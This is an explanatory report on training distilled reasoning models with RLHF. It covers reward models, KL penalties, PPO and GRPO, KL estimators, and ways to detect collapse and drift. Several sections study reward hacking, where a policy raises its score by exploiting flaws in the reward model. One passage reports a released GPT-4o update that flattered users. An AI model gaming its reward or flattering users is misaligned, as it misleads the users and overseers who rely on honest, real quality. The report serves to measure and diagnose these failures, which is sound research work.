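# Stability of reinforcement learning from human feedback on distilled reasoning models

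## How a distilled reasoning model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its main training so that it gives the answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to raise the score that the second model assigns. A distilled reasoning model is a small language model that learned to work through problems in writing by imitating the written work of a much stronger model. Developers have reason to combine the two methods, because distillation produces a model that can do competition mathematics at low cost, and RLHF makes a model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. But RLHF training sometimes fails on distilled models, and researchers disagree about the cause.

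### Pretraining and distillation

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question well. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

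Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training as pretraining, on a much smaller set of example responses. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning as a single update rule with different weights. In SFT, every token of the example has a weight of 1, so training pushes up the probability of all of them alike. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the response itself, and a token's weight can be large, small or negative depending on the reward. SFT never corrects the model's own mistakes, because the model trains only on text it didn't write.

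Distillation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of one model, the student, on text written by a stronger model, the teacher. (In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.) The best-known distilled reasoning models are the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek released in 2025. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how the company built their training data. For each problem, the DeepSeek-AI team sampled several solutions from an intermediate version of R1, each with a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. They kept the correct solutions and filtered out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 samples. Roughly 200,000 more samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and drew partly on data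 from DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model.

General samples average about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 6,100 for mathematics samples. General samples therefore make up over a fifth of the 804,745 items in the set but only about 6 per cent of the tokens, and nearly all the text that a student model imitates is long reasoning about mathematics and code.

The team trained six existing open models on this data for two to three passes each. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in a single attempt on AIME (an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils), MATH-500 (competition problems of mixed difficulty) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). It also includes the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison.

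| Model | Trained from | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
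| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on the science questions.

DeepSeek also tried training small models directly with reinforcement learning, as it had trained the large one. It trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, with rewards for verifiably correct answers. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, while the distilled model built from the same base scored 72.6. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, they scored 40.2 and 57.2 respectively. Early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model went worse. Their responses became repetitive as they got longer, and their AIME scores hardly changed. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3 on AIME, compared with 7.9 for the instruction-tuned version, so direct reinforcement learning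 can help at this size.

The gap probably arises because reinforcement learning can only reward correct solutions that the model already produces, and a small model produces few on hard problems. Distillation supplies correct solutions from the teacher. The comparison favors distillation slightly because it leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher, but once a good teacher exists, distillation is clearly more efficient.

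DeepSeek-AI applied only SFT to the distilled models. It left reinforcement learning on them to other researchers, though it expected that this could raise performance substantially. Anyone who wants such a model to follow human preferences as well has to add a reinforcement learning stage.

### The reward model

RLHF needs a number for how good a response is, and people are bad at giving consistent numbers. They are better at choosing between two responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way of turning choices into scores. Labellers see two responses to a prompt $x$ and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model, a much older statistical model of paired comparisons, supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

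$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_1$ is short for $r(x,y_1)$, the score of the first response to that prompt, $r_2$ is the same for the second, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three points 95 per cent. Only differences count: adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself.

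The reward model is a network that estimates $r$. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, started from the SFT model, removed the last layer (which turns the network's internal state into next-token predictions) and trained the rest to output a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss falls as the model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones.

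The preferences used in RLHF no longer always come from humans. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a helpfulness reward model for R1 on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the order of the responses randomised, and the team kept only pairs with a clear average margin. They also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses comparable across the dataset, so that the reward model would not simply learn to score by length.

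The helpfulness score covered only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate safety model scored the reasoning trace and the answer together. A reward model that scores the trace influences how a model reasons as well as what it tells the user, and a trace can be many times longer than the answer.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, a developer could train the policy to get the highest score possible. That goes badly, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling the responses it learned from, and a policy under pressure will find text that does not resemble them. So the standard objective subtracts a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy at the start of RLHF:

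$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. It becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has none under the reference. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and also preserves variety, since without it the policy can end up repeating one high-scoring answer.

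This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad \text{with weights} \quad w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by the constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a short derivation. It combines the reward and the penalty under one logarithm, which turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Some papers, such as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), write $\tau$ for $\beta$ and call it a temperature.

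To see how much depends on $\beta$, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores the first 0 and the second 1.

- At $\beta = 0.5$ the first answer keeps its weight of 0.9, since $\exp(0) = 1$. The second has a weight of $0.1 \times \exp(2) \approx 0.74$. The weights sum to 1.64, so the second answer's probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.45.
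- At $\beta = 0.1$ the second answer's weight is $0.1 \times \exp(10) \approx 2{,}203$, and its probability is above 0.99.

With the same reward, lowering the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 turned a rare answer into a near certainty. The reward gap needed to make the two answers equally likely is $\beta \ln 9$, which is 1.10 at $\beta = 0.5$ but only 0.22 at $\beta = 0.1$. At the lower value, reward model errors of about 0.22 would be enough to overturn a nine-to-one preference in the reference model.

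The formula depends on both the reward and the reference model. For a distilled reasoning model, the reference is normally the distilled model itself, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the style of reasoning that the student copied from its teacher. Researchers disagree about whether the distilled model is a good reference.

The solution also cannot be computed in practice for real text, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing $Z(x)$ by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. RLHF proper approaches the optimum in small steps, using sampled responses, and a sudden collapse in length or reward is a failure of that process. Reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model, is a problem with the optimum itself. If the reward is wrong, so is the optimum, and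 better training only makes the policy reach it sooner.

### How PPO and GRPO turn rewards into updates

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Both sample responses from the current policy, score them, and raise the probability of responses that scored higher than expected while lowering the probability of the rest. The difference between a response's score and the expected score is called its advantage. The two algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score.

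PPO trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. PPO uses this prediction as a baseline to compute an advantage for every token. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so a full PPO setup needs a lot of memory to hold four models (policy, reference, reward and value). The final reward is also hard to predict partway through a long reasoning trace, because a model that checks its own work may write something early and retract it later.

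PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much the advantages depend on the value model's estimates. At $\lambda = 1$, they are based on the actual reward. The DeepSeek-AI team compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$, but nearly as well at $\lambda = 1$.

GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 16 of them in R1's case, and uses the group as its own baseline:

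$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt provides no training signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences in preference scores count as much as large ones. Suppose a reward model gives four responses scores of 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9. Under Bradley–Terry, the best would win against the worst only 55 per cent of the time. Yet their advantages are +1.41 and −1.41, the same as if the scores had been 21, 20, 20 and 19.

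Both algorithms limit how far one batch of samples can move the policy. They compute the ratio of a response's probability (in practice, each token's) under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced the samples, and clip this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a common choice, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. Guo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. They report that a low value cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high value can make training unstable.

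Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch, whereas the KL penalty restrains how far it drifts from the reference model over the whole run. Because clipping starts afresh with each batch, a policy can stay within the clipping range at every step and still end up far from where it began.

PPO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each token's reward before computing advantages. GRPO makes the penalty a separate term in the objective, outside the clipping, and computes advantages from the raw rewards alone. This difference affects how the penalty scales with length. If a policy diverges from its reference by 0.01 per token on average and $\beta$ is 0.1, the total penalty under PPO is 0.5 for a 500-token answer and 5 for a 5,000-token trace, which could easily outweigh the difference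 in score between a good answer and a poor one. The DeepSeek-AI team warn that PPO's version may penalise length implicitly for this reason. In the form of GRPO that Wang and colleagues give, each response's penalty is averaged over its tokens, so the total does not grow with length in the same way.

The strength of the KL penalty varies widely in practice. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, where the rewards were mostly verifiable, Guo and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. They chose this weak constraint so that the policy could move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

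### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

The training method does not depend on where the reward comes from. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no reward model, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and return 1 or 0. Code can be run against a set of tests. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish programmatic checks from learned evaluators, which are proxies whose reliability depends on their training data and how they are used. Programmatic checks can also fail, since code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong, but persuasive wording cannot make an answer-matching program accept 41 when the correct answer is 42.

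A reasoning model is trained with both rule-based rewards and learned preference rewards because users ask for some things that rules can check and others that they can't. There is no test suite for a condolence letter, a clear explanation or a polite refusal of a dangerous request. R1 is a teacher model, not a distilled student, but its last training stage illustrates the mixture. Guo and colleagues used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. They kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. On general prompts, they used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

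The stage still worked as intended. R1's scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks that estimate how much people would like a model's answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics benchmark, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Preference rewards appear to have produced a large gain that mathematics rewards had not, but the stage used both, so their effects can't be separated using these scores.

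Results obtained with verifiable rewards do not automatically apply to training with a learned reward model, or the reverse. A run with verifiable rewards can show whether a distilled model remains stable under reinforcement learning at all, but not how it behaves when the reward comes from a fallible model that the policy may learn to exploit. Far more of the published work on distilled models uses verifiable rewards, so this distinction comes up often in this report.

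### What can go wrong

A distilled model's answers can shrink in the first steps of RLHF and stay short, which Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) call sequence length collapse in *Balanced Actor Initialization*. Its reward can drop and slowly recover, which they call a reward hockey stick, or drop and never recover. The reward can also rise while the answers get worse, or the policy can drift far from the reference model. Zheng and colleagues attribute these problems to the starting weights, which they think distillation has made too specialised to stay stable through the first updates. A rival explanation is that distillation leaves too little randomness in the model's outputs, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to choose between. Another is that the reward model is at fault. Researchers also disagree about whether to keep the reference model fixed, update it during training or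 drop it. Some proposed remedies instead change the order of the training stages. Distillation may not be the cause, and some of the shortening may be an improvement.

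## How collapse, reward hacking and drift are measured

During an RLHF run, the training software records several metrics at every step, and researchers periodically test saved copies of the model (checkpoints). A failure can't be identified from any single metric. For example, mean response length can halve because the model has stopped reasoning or because it has stopped repeating itself. Reward can rise because the answers got better or because the policy found a flaw in the reward model.

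### Length, reward and held-out tests

Mean response length is the average number of tokens in a sampled response, normally including the reasoning trace. It is easy to misread without the share of responses cut off at the run's length limit, because those responses are counted as exactly that long. Suppose half of a model's responses need 4,000 tokens and half need 20,000. The true mean is 12,000, but with a limit of 12,000 the recorded mean is 8,000. If the model then learns to finish the long responses in 10,000 tokens, the true mean drops by 5,000 but the recorded mean drops by only 1,000. The share cut off drops from 50 per cent to zero, which shows the change much more clearly.

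Low scores for cut-off responses can also push length down. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied RLHF to models they had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, with a limit of about 12,000 tokens. Their reward model normally received only the final answer, but when a response reached the limit before the reasoning ended, it received the whole unfinished text and usually scored it low. This encouraged brevity without an explicit length penalty. After RLHF, the 8-billion-parameter model used far fewer reasoning tokens and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 56.7 to 67.2, so a falling length curve is not by itself a sign of failure.

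The reward curve shows the mean score of the current batch. Only differences in score are meaningful, so the curve's level is arbitrary, and curves from two reward models should not be plotted on the same axis. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) handled this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

The recorded reward may also include terms other than the reward model's score. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from that score, so the curve can fall while the scores improve. Wang and colleagues assigned a score 10 points below the lowest in the batch to any response that mixed other languages into an answer to an English prompt. If one response in twenty mixes languages, the mean drops by at least half a point. A reward hockey stick is therefore worth explaining only if it also appears in the raw scores.

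Held-out tests, which use problems not used in training, measure ability more directly than the other measures in this section, but only the abilities they cover. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* run, RLHF raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 83.6 to 86.1, but its IFEval score fell from 70.8 to 50.1. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses obey instructions such as a word limit.

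A company can also release a model with a fault that none of its tests measured. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert describes a GPT-4o update, released by OpenAI in April 2025, that flattered users and agreed with nearly anything. Its training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmark results were good, and trial users preferred the new model. Some expert testers felt something was off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

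Published test scores may not show a collapse, because researchers often report the best checkpoint instead of the last one. In one set of experiments with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues picked each recipe's best checkpoint from before the run collapsed. The scores differed by a few points, but one recipe peaked at step 350 and another at step 950, and these step numbers are better evidence of stability than the scores.

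### Policy entropy and gradient norm

Policy entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The reported figure is an average over positions and responses. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06.

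When entropy nears zero, the responses to a prompt become nearly identical and earn nearly identical rewards, so GRPO provides little learning signal. But some decline comes with learning, because a model that can solve a problem should also be confident in its answer. Entropy on sampled text also varies with the prompts in the batch. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) avoided this variation by computing entropy on a fixed set of mathematics prompts.

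Steady entropy does not guarantee a good training run. When Wang and colleagues trained on programming problems with verifiable rewards, lower sampling temperatures gave steadier entropy but worse accuracy. Higher temperatures risked what they call entropy explosion, in which the model's uncertainty grows out of control.

Mean entropy can also miss a loss of variety. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, using another language model to choose the better of two drafts. In one highly rated checkpoint, 94 per cent of the stories began with the same line. Because an opening line is a small part of a story, mean entropy could stay reasonably high even when almost every story begins the same way.

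The gradient norm is the size of the update that a batch produces across all the model's parameters, before any clipping or scaling. A spike means that one batch is pushing the model unusually hard, and it can come just before a collapse. The norm does not show whether the push is in a good direction or which part of the objective caused it. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) traces spikes in diffusion language models to the formula used to estimate the KL penalty, and reports smooth gradients with another formula. A very small norm can mean either that the policy has converged or that the responses within each group all earned the same reward.

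### Drift and staleness

Papers often use "KL" for two different quantities. Drift, which the KL penalty restrains, is the divergence of the current policy from the frozen reference model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Staleness, which clipping restrains, is the divergence between the current policy and the slightly older policy that generated the samples, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$.

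Drift from the reference policy can be large while sample staleness is small, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues generated fresh samples before every update, so staleness was zero and the ratio between the sampling policy and the policy being updated was always exactly 1. Their standard recipe also removed the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective limited drift. At the start of a run that reuses old samples heavily, the samples are already out of date even though the policy has hardly left the reference.

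High drift means that the policy now writes differently from its starting point. Training is meant to change the policy, and drift doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The total divergence over a response grows with its length, while the average per token does not, and papers don't always make clear which figure they report.

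High staleness means that updates rely on data from an outdated version of the policy. It is common in asynchronous training, where some machines keep generating text while others update the model. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on mathematics and number puzzles, with verifiable rewards. Runs with no KL penalty became unstable, and a suitable KL penalty, which limits drift, stabilized them. Staleness and drift therefore interact, even though they measure different things.

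### Estimating KL from samples

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. GRPO uses the following formula for each token:

$$r - \log r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}{\pi(\text{token})}.$$

If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.8, then $r = 0.5$ and the estimate is $0.5 + 0.693 - 1 \approx 0.19$. The estimate is never negative and is zero only when the two probabilities are equal.

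The estimate equals the KL divergence only when averaged over tokens sampled from the policy. Suppose only one other token is possible. The reference gives it 0.6 and the policy 0.2, so $r = 3$ and the estimate is 0.901. The policy samples the first token 80 per cent of the time, so the average is $0.8 \times 0.193 + 0.2 \times 0.901 = 0.335$, which is the KL divergence. Rare tokens can dominate this average. If the reference gives a token 0.1 and the policy 0.001, the estimate for that token is about 94, so a spike in the recorded KL may come from a few samples of rare tokens.

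Researchers call this estimator K3. K1 is $-\log r$, and K2 is half the square of K1. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a good estimate of the divergence can still be a bad loss. Changing the policy changes both the formula's value at each token and which tokens the policy samples. Automatic differentiation, which computes the update, accounts only for the change in the formula's value at the sampled token. The errors are easy to calculate for the two-token example. In the table, "slope" means the rate of change with respect to the first token's probability.

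| Estimator | Formula | Average value (true KL: 0.335) | Average slope as a loss (true slope: 1.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $-\log r$ | 0.335 | 0 |
| K2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$ | 0.313 | 1.79 |
| K3 | $r - \log r - 1$ | 0.335 | 2.50 |

When K1 is used as a loss, it adds noise without restraining the policy, even though the logged KL is correct on average. K2 gives a slightly biased estimate of the KL, but its gradient is correct. K3's gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid that takes its value from K3 and its gradient from K2. All of these estimators become biased on samples from an older policy.

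Reversing the divergence changes the policy that training aims for. Tang and Munos give the new optimum as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, where $r$ now stands for the reward and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example of a prompt with two answers, the reference gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.1 and the scores differ by one point. At $\beta = 0.5$, the intended optimum gives that answer a probability of 0.45, and the reversed one gives it 0.59. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities are above 0.99 and 0.91, respectively. The error therefore loosens the constraint at $\beta = 0.5$ and tightens it at $\beta = 0.1$, so adjusting $\beta$ does not simply undo it.

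Each token in a response affects the tokens after it, but a loss computed token by token leaves out that influence, so even K2 gives only part of the gradient for the whole response.

The KL estimator's effect on training depends on whether it is placed in the reward or the loss. Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 with verifiable mathematics rewards on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. K1 subtracted from the reward, as in PPO, has the correct gradient and trained stably. K1 in the loss was unstable in several runs, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried. K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, was stable but scored lower than K1 in the reward. These runs used penalties of 0.05 to 1 and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. With a coefficient like R1's 0.001, the choice probably matters much less. But the estimator could cause a collapse in a run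 with a strong penalty, so a paper that attributes collapse to distillation should report which estimator it used.

### The gap between proxy and true reward

In studies of reward hacking, the proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on, and the true or gold reward is a better measure held out of training. The gold measure may be human judgment, a verifiable answer or a larger reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rise in the proxy with a fall in the true reward as the working sign of over-optimisation. This test misses exploits that were present from the start and those that raise the proxy without changing quality.

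Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy also does well on new prompts if the same reward model scores the responses. Testing on held-out prompts is therefore not enough to detect over-optimisation. Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to test it. This method catches errors peculiar to one reward model, but not a bias that runs through all the data, such as labellers' preference for long answers.

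Some gap between the proxy reward and the true reward is inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation favours high scores, so it can concentrate on responses whose scores are wrongly high, even when the reward model is accurate on average. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, the true reward keeps rising, but by half as much as the proxy. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

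Subtracting the proxy and true rewards only makes sense if they share a scale. Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by the size of its starting value, then add up the positive differences over the run to get an area under the "Goodhart gap". One of their curves swings to about −3 million, presumably because a starting value was close to zero. *Better Call Reward* (2026) uses the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window, which needs no common scale. In a healthy run, the correlation stays near 1. It can also drop when both rewards have levelled off and only noise is left, so it helps to plot the two reward curves as well.

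### The over-optimisation law

Gao and colleagues measured the gap systematically in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies with PPO. The gold reward first rose and then fell, and it followed

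$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where the reference is the starting policy and the divergence covers the whole response. The constant $a$ sets how quickly reward rises and $b$ how soon the errors catch up. With larger proxy models, $a$ barely changed and $b$ shrank.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the slope is $0.5 - 0.5\log d$. It reaches zero at $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL of about 7.4, where the gold reward peaks at 1.36. The reward falls to 0.98 at a KL of 25 and is back to zero at about 55. The location of the peak is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves it to a KL of about 20. Using this law to set a safe KL limit therefore requires first fitting the constants for the reward model in use.

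Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than it supports Gao's formula. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in models trained directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgments of summaries as the gold measure. Gao's formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) picked the best of many samples by proxy score and found that the size of the decline in gold reward depended on which model served as gold.

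*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, \mathrm{KL})}$, up to constants, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. More drift therefore stops helping once the KL passes roughly $\log M$. Adding data raises this ceiling slowly. If the ceiling were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40 per cent. The paper's measurements fit the theory well, but they come from selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed model, not from training a policy.

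Raychev and colleagues, who did train policies, found that gold ratings kept rising as they loosened the penalty to the weakest setting they tried. In another run, with a judge that reasoned before choosing, the gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. They do not claim a law relating reward to KL. None of these experiments trained a policy to write long reasoning traces, so the formula is best treated as historical background, and a peak at a particular KL should not be assumed to apply to distilled reasoning models.

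### Arena-Hard, style control and model judges

Many RLHF papers use Arena-Hard as a truer measure of answer quality than the training reward. It consists of 500 difficult prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A strong language model compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

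Judges tend to like long, heavily formatted answers. Style control discounts this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z.$$

Here $z$ lists the differences in length, headings, bold text and bullet points, $\gamma$ is how much each one affects the judge's choice, and $s_A - s_B$ is what remains after accounting for them. A model that wins 60 per cent of comparisons has log-odds of 0.41. If its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53 per cent.

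Controlling for style can change which recipe looks best. In Wang and colleagues' runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, a technique that squashed extreme rewards raised the plain Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-controlled score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. The training curves also showed the policy raising its reward by writing longer answers. Length stayed much steadier with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

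Style control may discount an answer for its length even when it is longer because it contains more. It also doesn't correct for flattery or confident mistakes, which are not among its style features. Scores without style control are even harder to interpret. In *Balanced Actor Initialization*, RLHF cut a distilled model's Arena-Hard score from 34.6 to 16.0, with Google's Gemini as judge, while its MATH score stayed at about 77.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Gemini gives higher scores for clear reasoning patterns and coherent answers. The RLHF model may have become less helpful or lost the style that Gemini scores highly.

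The choice of judge can also decide the result. Raychev and colleagues found that judges trained to give a bare verdict usually led to better-rated stories than judges trained to reason first. But the gold model that rated the stories also gave bare verdicts and came from the same Qwen3 family as the judges. When a different, larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the bare-verdict side in 42, about half. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how good a policy it will train. One judge that scored 79.2 per cent trained a better policy than a later version that scored 82.3 per cent.

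### Signals and their harmless lookalikes

| Failure | What it looks like | Harmless changes that look the same | What helps tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence length collapse | Mean length falls within the first steps and stays low | Less repetition; more responses finishing within the limit | Share cut off; accuracy on hard problems |
| Reward hockey stick | Reward drops early, stays low, then recovers | A growing KL penalty inside the recorded reward; a run of harder prompts | Raw scores on a fixed set of prompts |
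| Reward collapse | Reward falls steeply and stays down, sometimes with gradient spikes | A change of reward scale, penalty or prompt mix | Raw scores; reading samples; held-out tests |
| Reward hacking | Proxy reward rises while a truer measure stalls or falls, often with longer or more uniform answers | Longer answers that contain more; noise in the judge | Style-controlled scores; a second judge from another model family |
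| Loss of variety | Entropy nears zero and samples become alike | Justified confidence on problems the model can solve | Number of distinct correct solutions; share of groups with equal rewards |
| Entropy explosion | Entropy climbs and text becomes incoherent | More exploration after a rise in sampling temperature | Held-out accuracy; reading samples |
| Harmful drift | KL from the reference climbs and untrained skills decline | Ordinary learning; longer responses, if KL is summed over tokens | KL per token; tests outside the training domain |
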